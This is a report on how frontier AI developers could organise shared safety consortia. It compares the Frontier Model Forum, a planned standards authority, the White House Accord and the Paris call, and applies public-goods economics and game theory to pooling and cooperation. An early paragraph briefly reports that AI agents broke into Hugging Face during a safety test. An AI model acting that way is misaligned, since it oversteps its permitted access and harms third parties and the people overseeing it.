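# How to design a safety consortium of AI developers

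## What a safety consortium is and which ones exist

A safety consortium is a group of two or more competing AI developers that put resources for safety under joint rules. These shared resources, called the pool, can be money, computing power, staff, information or protective measures. The idea mostly concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, researchers and investors, but they face many of the same technical dangers, and a serious accident at one company could affect people who have never used its products.

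AI companies have run joint safety work since 2023, and the subject became urgent in 2026. In July, during a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow development. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month six companies had signed a safety accord with the White House, and a declaration from Paris followed in November. Of the four arrangements that matter most in December 2026, one is a working consortium, one is a plan for a consortium, and two pool nothing.

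### What counts as a consortium

A consortium differs from ordinary business between rivals because its members agree on joint rules. For example, two developers that hire the same testing firm form a small consortium if they agree on what the firm must test, how they split the bill and what happens when a model fails. Without such an agreement, they are only separate customers of the same firm.

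A trade association manages an industry's relations with the outside world. Its members pay dues, and its staff lobby, publish and negotiate on their behalf. A company can belong for years without changing how it builds its products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acts as both a trade association and a safety consortium.

A pledge is a looser arrangement in which several companies sign one text and promise the same measures, but each pays for and runs its own measures and largely judges the result itself. The White House accord works this way. A pledge can raise standards across an industry, but the developers don't share resources such as computers or test results.

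A government testing institute examines developers from outside, under public authority. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Developers can cooperate with it and give it access to their models, but they do not run it. A public institute can also be unstable. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 and that the centre had no permanent head after him.

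Developers can pool five kinds of resource:

- Money. Grants from the AI Safety Fund appear among the announcements on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.
- Computing power. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants the industry to finance the computing that a common body would need for testing models on a large scale.
- Staff. The founders of the Forum promised in their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, that it would draw on the technical and operational expertise of their companies.
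- Information. The Forum announced an agreement in March 2025 under which companies share what they learn about threats and vulnerabilities.
- Safeguards. A shared safeguard is a protective measure on which several members rely, such as a common filter, a testing firm or an emergency team. The joint scheme for certifying auditors that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be one.

Consortia also differ in what their joint rules govern. A research pool pays for studies and tools that all members may use. An information exchange sets out who must tell whom about an attack or a dangerous flaw, and how the recipients may use that information. A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator. An operating consortium runs a shared safeguard, such as an emergency team that any member can call. A single body may do several of these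 things. Loose rules are enough for a research pool, where the worst outcome is usually wasted money, but an emergency team needs tighter ones because members will rely on it when planning their own precautions.

### Basic concepts

Much of what a safety consortium produces is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. For example, a published method for detecting deception in AI models helps both the developer that funded the research and rivals that did not. Developers are therefore tempted to free ride, benefiting from the work while leaving others to pay for it. If every developer does this, too little of the work gets done, even though all of them would gain from it.

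Moral hazard means taking less care because someone or something else bears part of the risk. A developer that trusts a common filter to catch dangerous requests may do less to teach its own model to refuse them. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a member's own precautions and the shared safeguards. Moral hazard can keep it higher than the quality of the filter alone would suggest, and in a bad case a new safeguard can leave the public no safer than before.

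Adverse selection is the tendency of a scheme to attract the members with the most to hide or the most to gain from its protection. Suppose a consortium offers emergency help for a flat fee. This is a bargain for a careless developer that expects to need help often, but a poor deal for a careful one, which therefore has a reason to stay away.

A body has legitimacy when those bound or affected by its decisions accept its right to make them. Even if three large companies write a technically excellent rule, smaller competitors, governments or the public may reject the companies' right to impose it.

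These problems suggest five criteria for judging a consortium: adequate resources for the work it takes on, real cooperation among companies that otherwise compete, independent monitoring, speed, and legitimacy. Monitoring is independent when the person or body checking a member is neither appointed nor paid by that member. Speed depends heavily on the decision rule, which is the share of members, or the officer, whose agreement is enough for the consortium to act. The list combines questions from research on collective action and industry self-regulation, and does not follow any single author's list. The criteria can conflict. For instance, a wide membership helps legitimacy but can slow urgent decisions by involving more people.

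### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. They gave it four objectives: advance safety research, identify good practices for developing and deploying models, share knowledge about risks with governments, universities and civil society, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The last objective has little to do with making models safe and would suit a trade association just as well.

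For the first year, the founders planned a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). They also listed topics for joint research, including scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems whose output they cannot fully check) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer). Finally, they wanted secure channels for companies and governments to tell each other about risks.

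Membership is open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint projects. The announcement that Google published defines a frontier model as a large-scale model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition covers only models that nobody has built yet. As a working rule, it identifies the few companies with the most advanced models, and the threshold rises as the technology advances. The founders did not say who would judge whether an applicant's commitment to safety is strong enough, or how a member whose commitment weakens could be removed.

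Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, bringing its membership to six. The founding companies had promised to write a charter, arrange funding, and set up a working group and an executive board to lead the Forum. They announced an executive director in October 2023. They also promised an advisory board of outsiders with varied backgrounds to help guide strategy, though the companies keep control under this plan.

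The Frontier Model Forum's public output is mostly guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and 5 technical reports, on subjects from red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) to AI agent security and incident reporting. Anyone may use these texts, so they are public goods. The Forum has also done ordinary trade association work, sending five formal comments to the US government and testifying before a House subcommittee in June 2026.

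The Forum nonetheless meets the definition of a consortium, since its members share money, expertise and information under common arrangements. It is weak by design, because the founding companies gave it no power to inspect a member, delay a model or impose a penalty. A developer that ignores one of its briefs may lose some standing among its peers, but nothing else.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

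On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed a stronger option, a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Hassabis left open whether the body would be a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Straits Times reported him as saying that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for excellent technical staff and computing power.

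The companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

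So the three companies went ahead by themselves. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first detailed account of a standards body without government oversight, with a launch hoped for by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working title is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Almost everything publicly known about its design comes from that article and its unnamed sources. On 15 September, OpenAI had confirmed that the joint project existed, but not these details.

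According to 李, the working group envisions four tasks for the Authority. It would support outside testing of models before their release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would spell out what developers must do to honour their existing voluntary safety commitments, many of which are vague enough for two companies to carry them out quite differently. It would also certify auditing firms and individual auditors, which matters because a developer that wanted a lenient auditor would have to find one on the approved list.

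Members of the group disagree about whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt that its resources can keep up with increasingly complex models, and ETV Bharat reported similar worries about CAISI's technical expertise and funding. Some members therefore want the Authority to run its own tests in addition to CAISI's. In-house testing would make the Authority far more expensive and require each company to open unreleased models to an organisation that its closest rivals help to run. A body that only wrote standards would avoid both problems, but it would have to rely on CAISI and commercial testers to learn whether a model met the standards. The group has not settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

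The Authority's scope is also unsettled. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The standards could apply to their models later if those models reached a capability threshold. The Authority would set that threshold, so its founders would have considerable influence over which competitors face assessment. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

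The working group has discussed several people for chief executive and chair: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. Its candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano would bring both experience of government testing and a tie to one of the founding companies. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list by late September.

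The Authority would only partly resemble FINRA. In both, the industry writes its own rules and pays for the staff who apply them. But FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and it works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three companies have dropped government oversight from their plan, and Stan found no account of what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

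As of December 2026, there is no good evidence that the Authority has launched, so it is best treated as a plan. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but the claim is weak evidence without confirmation from one of the three companies or a major news outlet, and it conflicts with the timetable reported weeks earlier. In early December, the White House needed a common channel to the large developers and turned to the Frontier Model Forum, as described below, which also suggests that the Authority had not launched.

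### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted the leading US AI companies, and six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a set of commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the title Trump published it under, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

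The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company installs internal controls that track what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team with enough authority makes sure that the controls work in practice. An external auditor evaluates the controls and the team. An independent committee of the company's board supervises the team and reviews the auditor's findings.

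The design guards against some failures, such as a safety team whose warnings never reach the directors. But each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence, and the committee is made up of the company's own directors. An auditor that the company chooses and pays is not an independent monitor in the sense given above, even if its work is honest. The Cato Institute sees the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the rigidity of government licensing. That may be right about cost and flexibility, but the auditor still has an interest in keeping the client.

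Enforcement is uncertain. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the White House announced no mechanism to enforce them. The Cato Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might act against a company that breaks a public promise. But Duball observed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, not the commission. The accord has no test for whether a company's controls are "robust" and lists no sanctions. A new developer that hasn't signed the accord has no duties under it.

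An AI task force represents the government in this arrangement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December it met the companies and agreed on dates, which the broadcaster CNA published from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. Those controls should, among other things, keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have in place minimum internal standards for the controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance. The December statement names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI.

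These dates are the first part of the accord that an outsider can check, but they cover only preparations, so a company could meet every deadline by the end of January without an auditor having examined any of its models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the companies have no deadline for completing an audit, nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, and there is no clear penalty for missing a date.

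The accord is a pledge rather than a consortium, because each signatory builds and pays for its own controls, but it has moved slightly towards joint organisation. Faisal, citing the news site Semafor, writes that the task force will now communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum instead of dealing with each firm separately. If so, the Forum will speak to the government on behalf of some companies that are not among the six members it has announced, including Nvidia and SpaceX.

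Some audits that are now voluntary could become mandatory by law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

### The Paris call

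In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site.

The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of dangers and shut down failing systems before the failure spreads. The signatories also agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limits and risks, and to develop and follow common technical standards. Acting on several of these promises together would require pooled resources. Common standards need people to draft them, and an early warning is of little use unless someone is on duty to receive it and knows whom to call. BetaKit describes no joint fund, staff or warning centre and found it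 unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, but the declaration remains open to them.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that take part in all four arrangements. Google is not part of the Paris call. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the accord, but it is not helping to plan the Authority, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord. A rule adopted by any one of these bodies would therefore not cover at least one large developer, and the developers most willing to join would do most of the work.

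The table compares the four arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | What it pools | Who decides | Who checks the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (since July 2023) | Money for research, expertise, information, published tests and guidance | The member companies, through an executive board; an advisory board gives advice | Nobody, under the founding plan |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned, no confirmed launch) | Nothing yet; the plan includes common standards and certification of auditors, possibly testing staff and computing power | Not settled; a working group of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is designing it | Certified auditors and outside testers, possibly its own testers |
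| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | **Nothing** | Each company for itself, with dates agreed with the White House task force | An auditor of the company's choice and a committee of its own board |
| Paris call (November 2026) | **Nothing** so far | Each signatory for itself | Independent testers, to an extent not yet clear |

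## How much to pool and who pays

Developers put very little of their spending into a common pool, as the theory of free riding predicts. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply that theory to AI safety and warn that companies may invest too little in it.

### Why voluntary pools come out too small

A made-up example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose five equal developers can pay into a common pool for safety research. If the pool holds G million dollars, each developer gains 40√G million dollars by avoiding accidents and work it would otherwise have to do alone. The square root means that the first million dollars buys more safety than the thousandth, which is realistic.

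A self-interested developer will add a dollar to the pool as long as it gets more than a dollar of benefit in return. The benefit from one more dollar is the derivative of 40√G, which is 20/√G. This equals 1 when √G is 20, so no developer has a reason to add to the pool once it reaches G = 400, or $400 million.

If the five developers decided together, they would count the benefit to all five. One more dollar brings the group 5 × 20/√G, or 100/√G, which equals 1 when G = 10,000. The best pool for the group is therefore $10 billion, 25 times the voluntary pool.

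All five developers would be better off with a $10 billion pool than with a $400 million one. If they split $400 million equally, each pays $80 million and gains $800 million, for a net gain of $720 million. If they split $10 billion equally, each pays $2 billion and gains $4 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. But if four of them pay $2 billion each and the fifth pays nothing, the pool still holds $8 billion. The fifth then gains about $3.6 billion, which is more than the $2 billion it would net by paying. The other four have the same incentive not to pay.

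The factor of 25 comes from assuming that benefits grow with the square root of the pool. If they followed a logarithm, which flattens out faster, the best pool would be only five times the voluntary one. Voluntary funding falls short whatever the exact curve, and the shortfall grows with membership. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that adding identical members raises the best total but leaves the voluntary total unchanged. In the example, a sixth developer would raise the best pool to $14.4 billion and leave the voluntary pool at $400 million.

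When members are unequal, Varian finds that the one with the most to gain relative to its costs pays for everything and the rest free-ride. If one of the five developers gained 60√G, it would want a pool of $900 million and pay for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a very large developer could do the same in a consortium. The pool would then depend on that company's budget and probably on its research interests.

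Even the $10 billion pool is based only on what the five developers gain. People who would suffer from an accident at one of these companies also benefit from the research, so the best pool for society is larger. This is the main argument for adding public money to the members' contributions.

### Best shots and weakest links

In the example, only the sum of the contributions matters. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that many public goods work differently. Varian applies Hirshleifer's three cases to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with a walled city. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the combined work of all the builders. In the weakest link case, attackers come over the lowest point, so only the smallest effort counts. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

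The temptation to free ride is different in each case. Under best shot, one member does the work while the others wait for it. Under weakest link, a member that does less lowers everyone's protection, including its own, so it can't rely on a stronger member's effort. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute one after another and found the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

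With weakest-link goods, however, no member gains by doing more than the laxest one, so the whole group can get stuck at a low level. Varian shows that if one member visibly sets a high standard first, the others have reason to match it, up to the level that the least motivated member is willing to pay for. A larger group is more likely to include a member who finds protection unusually expensive, which would lower that limit.

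Safety research is mostly a best-shot good, meaning that its value depends on the best single result. Once one team has published a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, weaker methods add little. Nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, so it makes sense to use the pool to fund several strong attempts rather than give each member an equal grant. Some research, such as collecting examples of the ways models fail, is closer to a total-effort good, where each contribution adds to the result.

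Evaluation involves different kinds of task. Designing a good test is a best-shot task because everybody can use the result. Running tests is closer to a total-effort task, since another week of searching may turn up another flaw. But if one member releases a dangerous model without testing it, the other members' thorough testing doesn't protect the public from that model.

The security of model weights is the clearest weakest-link case. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If several companies hold models of similar capability, the thief needs to break into only one company. The models are rarely quite equal, and stealing a strong one does more damage than stealing a weak one. Cornes (2007) studied such in-between cases, called "weaker link", in which low contributions matter most but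 the others still count.

Emergency response is partly a best-shot task, because one excellent team is enough to work out how to stop an attack. But stopping the attack everywhere requires every member to install the fix, so the emergency lasts until the slowest member has done so.

When the group is only as well protected as its weakest member, how the consortium divides the money matters more than how much it has. Suppose, again for illustration, that $10 million raises a company's security by one point. Four members stand at 8 points and the fifth at 3, so the group's protection is 3. A common fund of $100 million, split equally, gives each member two more points and raises the group to 5. Spending $50 million on the weakest member alone raises the group to 8, which would take $250 million if the money were split equally.

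The money helps only if it pays for protection that the weakest member would not have bought anyway. A cash grant may replace that member's own security budget. The consortium can reduce this risk by supplying engineers or equipment directly and by paying only for work above a minimum that every member funds itself. If the member has plenty of money but doesn't care enough about security, requiring better security as a condition of membership will probably do more than a subsidy.

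### What developers pool today

The best-documented common fund among frontier developers is the AI Safety Fund, which the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum set up with several philanthropic donors in October 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the fund at more than $10 million, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists it at $12 million. Both totals include the donors' money, so the companies' share is smaller.

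| Item | Amount | Yearly or one-off |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, all donors | $10 million to $12 million | One-off |
| First round of grants, 2024 | $4 million to 12 recipients | One-off |
| Second round of grants, 2025 | More than $5.2 million to 11 recipients | One-off |
| Forum's operating revenue, financial year 2024 | $2 million | Yearly |
| Forum's operating revenue, financial year 2025 | $3 million | Yearly |

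The grants have produced tools that all developers can use. One recipient, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions for measuring whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The test is a good use of a small pool because one strong test serves the whole industry.

The fund is slow, though, and it is running out of money. The Frontier Model Forum invited proposals for the second round in late 2024 and awarded the grants in November 2025. It received more than 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so roughly nine in ten applicants got nothing. After both rounds, less than $3 million of the $12 million remains, before subtracting administrative costs, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that tackle urgent obstacles.

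The fund has also lost its outside administrator. The Meridian Institute ran it at first, and an earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page stressed Meridian's independence. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Representatives of the member companies oversee the Forum, so a body the developers control now manages money meant partly for outside evaluation of their models. There is no sign that this has distorted a grant, but a new outside administrator would remove doubts about the developers' influence.

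The Frontier Model Forum's own budget comes from members' fees, according to its *Our mission* page. With six members, $3 million is an average of $500,000 each. The share the Forum spent on programmes rose from 55% to 61% between the two financial years, while the share spent on administration fell from 42% to 35%.

These accounts leave out what the companies spend on safety internally, which would be the most useful comparison. Even without that figure, one hire shows that the members could afford a much larger pool. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta, a Forum member, recruited an AI specialist from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. That one-off commitment was not safety spending, but it is about 17 times the size of the entire AI Safety Fund.

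### SEMATECH, the American chip consortium

Rival companies have pooled far more than this before. In 1987, worried about Japanese competition, 14 American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve their semiconductor manufacturing. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts its budget at roughly $200 million a year. The Defense Department matched the members' payments with up to $100 million a year. Members also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical employees, for stays of 6 to 30 months.

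Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Because of these limits, a firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5% of them, while one with sales of $10 billion would have paid 0.15%. Executives at smaller chipmakers, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

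SEMATECH also tried to reserve some benefits for paying members. At first, equipment makers that developed a machine with its help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. The rule gave companies a reason to join, but outsiders and the equipment makers objected strongly, and the consortium suspended it in 1991. A safety consortium has an even weaker case for excluding non-members, because withholding a method for preventing dangerous failures would bring in dues but leave the public less safe.

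Irwin and Klenow then studied how membership changed companies' total research spending, including their dues, by comparing members with other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. They allowed for each firm's age, its past spending and conditions in the industry that year. The share of sales that went to research was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower at member firms. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated that SEMATECH had cut members' spending by about $300 million a year.

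They interpret the cut in spending as a reduction in duplicated research. If 14 companies would each have tested the same new machine, one joint test can replace 14, and every company learns as much for less money. They also considered whether members had joined to commit one another to research that each would otherwise have left to its rivals. In that case spending should have risen by up to $100 million a year, but it fell.

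But spending would also fall if members made less effort and relied on the consortium to do the research. Results could distinguish the two explanations, but the productivity figures Irwin and Klenow examined varied too much to reveal any effect. Members' profits seem to have risen relative to those of other firms, but this fits both explanations, since a company that cuts research saves money at first whether or not the research was redundant.

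The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, re-ran the analysis with some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. A fall of about one percentage point shrank to a hundredth of a point in one version, but a fall of about 1.5 points remained in another that gave larger firms more weight. When they added more companies and data up to 1998, the results still varied a good deal between methods. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

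They also dispute that lower spending proves less duplication. A firm commitment to joint research can reduce total spending when each company's work does little for the others. Sharing can also increase spending, because cheap joint groundwork may justify further projects that a company could not have afforded alone.

The best evidence that SEMATECH was worth its price came later. In a second paper, *SEMATECH* (1996), Irwin and Klenow reasoned that if the consortium saved its members money, they might replace any funding the government withdrew. Federal support ended that year, and according to Flamm and Wang, the members then paid more than they had before. They evidently found the consortium useful, but that could be merely because it let them cut their research budgets.

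The difference between the two explanations matters more in AI safety than in chipmaking, because some duplication is valuable in safety work. Two teams that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes. A safety consortium should therefore record each member's safety spending and headcount before the member joins and every year afterwards. It should also require members to keep up their own safety work, at least for the first few years.

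### Rules for dividing the bill

Equal shares are the simplest rule. They suit a group of similar companies, but frontier developers differ greatly in size. Imagine a pool of $200 million a year and five members with revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. With equal shares, each pays $40 million, which is 0.08% of revenue for the largest company and 1% for the smallest. If each pays 0.2% of its revenue instead, the largest pays $100 million and the smallest $8 million. But a company paying half the bill will expect a large say in how the consortium spends the money. Irwin and Klenow report that the larger members of SEMATECH had a reputation for this.

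Revenue is also a poor measure of how much frontier AI a company builds. Google earns money from advertising and Amazon from retail, while a new developer may train a very powerful model before it earns much. Members could count only revenue from AI, but they would then argue about which products to include. The consortium could instead base dues on the computing power used to train and run frontier models, which is closer to the activity that creates the risk. Companies could also pay in kind by giving safety researchers time on their machines, and Felstead suggests that pooled computing could especially help smaller developers. The consortium would need access to members' usage records. It should exempt computing used for safety research, or the dues would discourage the work they are supposed to support.

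Matching gives each developer more reason to pay. In the earlier example, suppose a government adds one dollar for each dollar that a developer pays. A dollar from a developer now puts two dollars in the pool, so each developer wants the pool to grow until 40/√G equals 1, at $1.6 billion. The developers together pay $800 million of that, twice as much as before. For the pool to reach $10 billion, the government would have to add four dollars for each dollar from a developer, or $8 billion in total. The members could get the same result without a government if each promised to match every dollar that any other member paid. One dollar from a developer would then bring in four more from its rivals, and each would want the full $10 billion.

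A conditional pledge works similarly. Each of the five developers promises $2 billion, but only if the other four promise the same. A company that refuses can expect the deal to fail and the pool to return to the voluntary $400 million, rather than expecting to benefit from $8 billion contributed by the others. It would gain at most $800 million from the voluntary pool, compared with $2 billion from signing, so signing is the better choice.

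Companies may not believe the deal would really collapse if one of them refused. The other four could still do well by forming a $6.4 billion pool among themselves, and the one outside would gain $3.2 billion from it without paying. A company that foresees this has good reason to hold out. Requiring everybody to sign also gives the least willing developer a veto. One way to limit the problem is to set the threshold slightly below full membership and have an outside body hold the pledges, returning them if too few companies sign by a fixed date. A government could make the deadline more believable by offering matching money only if the threshold is met.

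For goods that depend on total effort, members should also sign their pledges at the same time. Varian finds that contributing one after another never produces more of such a good than contributing together, and sometimes produces less, because the company that moves first can commit to paying nothing and leave the next one to pay. The advice is the opposite for weakest-link goods such as security, where a strong first mover helps.

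Compulsory dues in proportion to computing power, with a low minimum, are probably the best way to fund most consortia. The dues might also be adjusted for the risk each member creates. A conditional pledge can get the funding started, and a public match can pay for benefits to people outside the industry. Flamm and Wang's survey of economic theory supports making dues compulsory. In the standard models, a joint venture produces the most useful research when members commit to its funding together, and the least when each decides for itself how much to pay.

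### Testing whether a pool is large enough

The $10 billion in the example depends on an imaginary benefit curve, and nobody can measure the real one. Costs are much easier to estimate, so a practical way to test a pool's size is to start by estimating what it would cost to do each of the consortium's tasks properly.

For example, an emergency team that members can call at any hour needs about five full-time employees for each post, because staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. A team with three posts needs 15 people. Assuming each costs $500,000 a year with equipment and overheads, the team costs $7.5 million a year before any spending on computing. The Forum's revenue in the 2025 financial year would cover 40% of that.

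The spending of METR, the non-profit evaluator, gives an actual figure for the cost of testing. Its tax filing, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, shows expenses of $8.2 million in 2024. Adding an evaluator of that size to the emergency team brings the total to nearly $16 million a year, about five times the Forum's revenue. The AI Safety Fund's full $12 million would have paid for both for about nine months. Testing the much more capable models of 2026 is likely to cost more than METR spent in 2024.

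The consortium should then compare the bill with the money it can count on. A one-off gift can pay for a study or a new test, but permanent staff need income that will still arrive in three years. SEMATECH required members to give two years' notice before leaving, which gave it some time to adjust. Money that members move from their own safety budgets does not count as new. The bill should also include the cost of bringing the least protected member up to the common standard, and auditors' fees if the consortium pays them.

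If the money falls short, the consortium should drop whole tasks and tell its members which ones. Running every task on half its budget is especially dangerous for an emergency service, because a member under attack at night may find that nobody answers.

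## Why competitors cooperate and what competition law allows

Even a well-funded consortium can fail if its members break their promises. A developer can pay its dues and still hide a flaw in its model, or skip the agreed tests to release a month before a rival. Whether it does depends largely on what it expects to lose afterwards.

### When rivals keep a bargain

Suppose two developers agree to test every model thoroughly before release. Each year, each of them either keeps the agreement or cheats by cutting the tests short. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma and describe it with three yearly payoffs:

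- T, the temptation, is what a developer gets in a year when it cheats and its rival does not.
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both keep the agreement.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A payoff of 1 next year is worth δ (delta) today, where δ is between 0 and 1. We also assume that once one developer cheats, the other never cooperates again.

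A developer that keeps the agreement gets R every year, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. One that cheats gets T in the first year and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5. The table compares the two choices for three values of δ.

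| δ | Total value of keeping the agreement | Total value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |

Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two developers that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however much they value the future.

δ depends on patience and on the chance that the competition will continue. Take a developer that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's. If it sees a 20% chance that the race will end within a year, because one company pulls too far ahead for anyone to catch it, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and it keeps the agreement. If it puts that chance at 50%, its δ falls to 0.45 and cheating pays. A rival's threat to retaliate next year means little to a company that expects to have won or lost by then.

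The temptation to defect may also grow as the race nears its end. If being first is worth 20 instead of 5, cooperation requires a δ of at least 17/19, or about 0.89. This is a serious problem for frontier AI. Amodei warns in his essay of 12 September, summarised in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, that developers now use AI to build better AI and that the time between model generations is shrinking. Developers will be least willing to cooperate when they conclude the race is nearly over, which is also when the danger is greatest.

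Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If a developer can cheat for two years before its rival notices, it collects T twice, and cooperation holds only if δ² is at least 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.71 or higher. A consortium that finds violations within weeks can therefore keep members cooperating who would cheat if checks were yearly.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five conditions that help rivals cooperate, most of which correspond to a term in the model. A larger shared benefit from safety raises R. A smaller advantage from cheating lowers T. For example, a manufacturer gains little by ignoring the USB standard, because its product will fit almost nothing. A shared downside, such as an accident that destroys public trust in the whole industry, lowers P. The article also recommends building trust and limiting the harm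 to a company when a rival cheats. The formula leaves out that harm because it assumes that the rival keeps its word until somebody cheats, but a company that doubts its rival will worry about the harm a great deal.

The model's punishment is a poor fit for safety work. If one member skips its tests and the others retaliate by skipping theirs, the public faces several untested AI systems instead of one. A consortium needs a penalty that hurts the member that cheated without lowering anyone's precautions.

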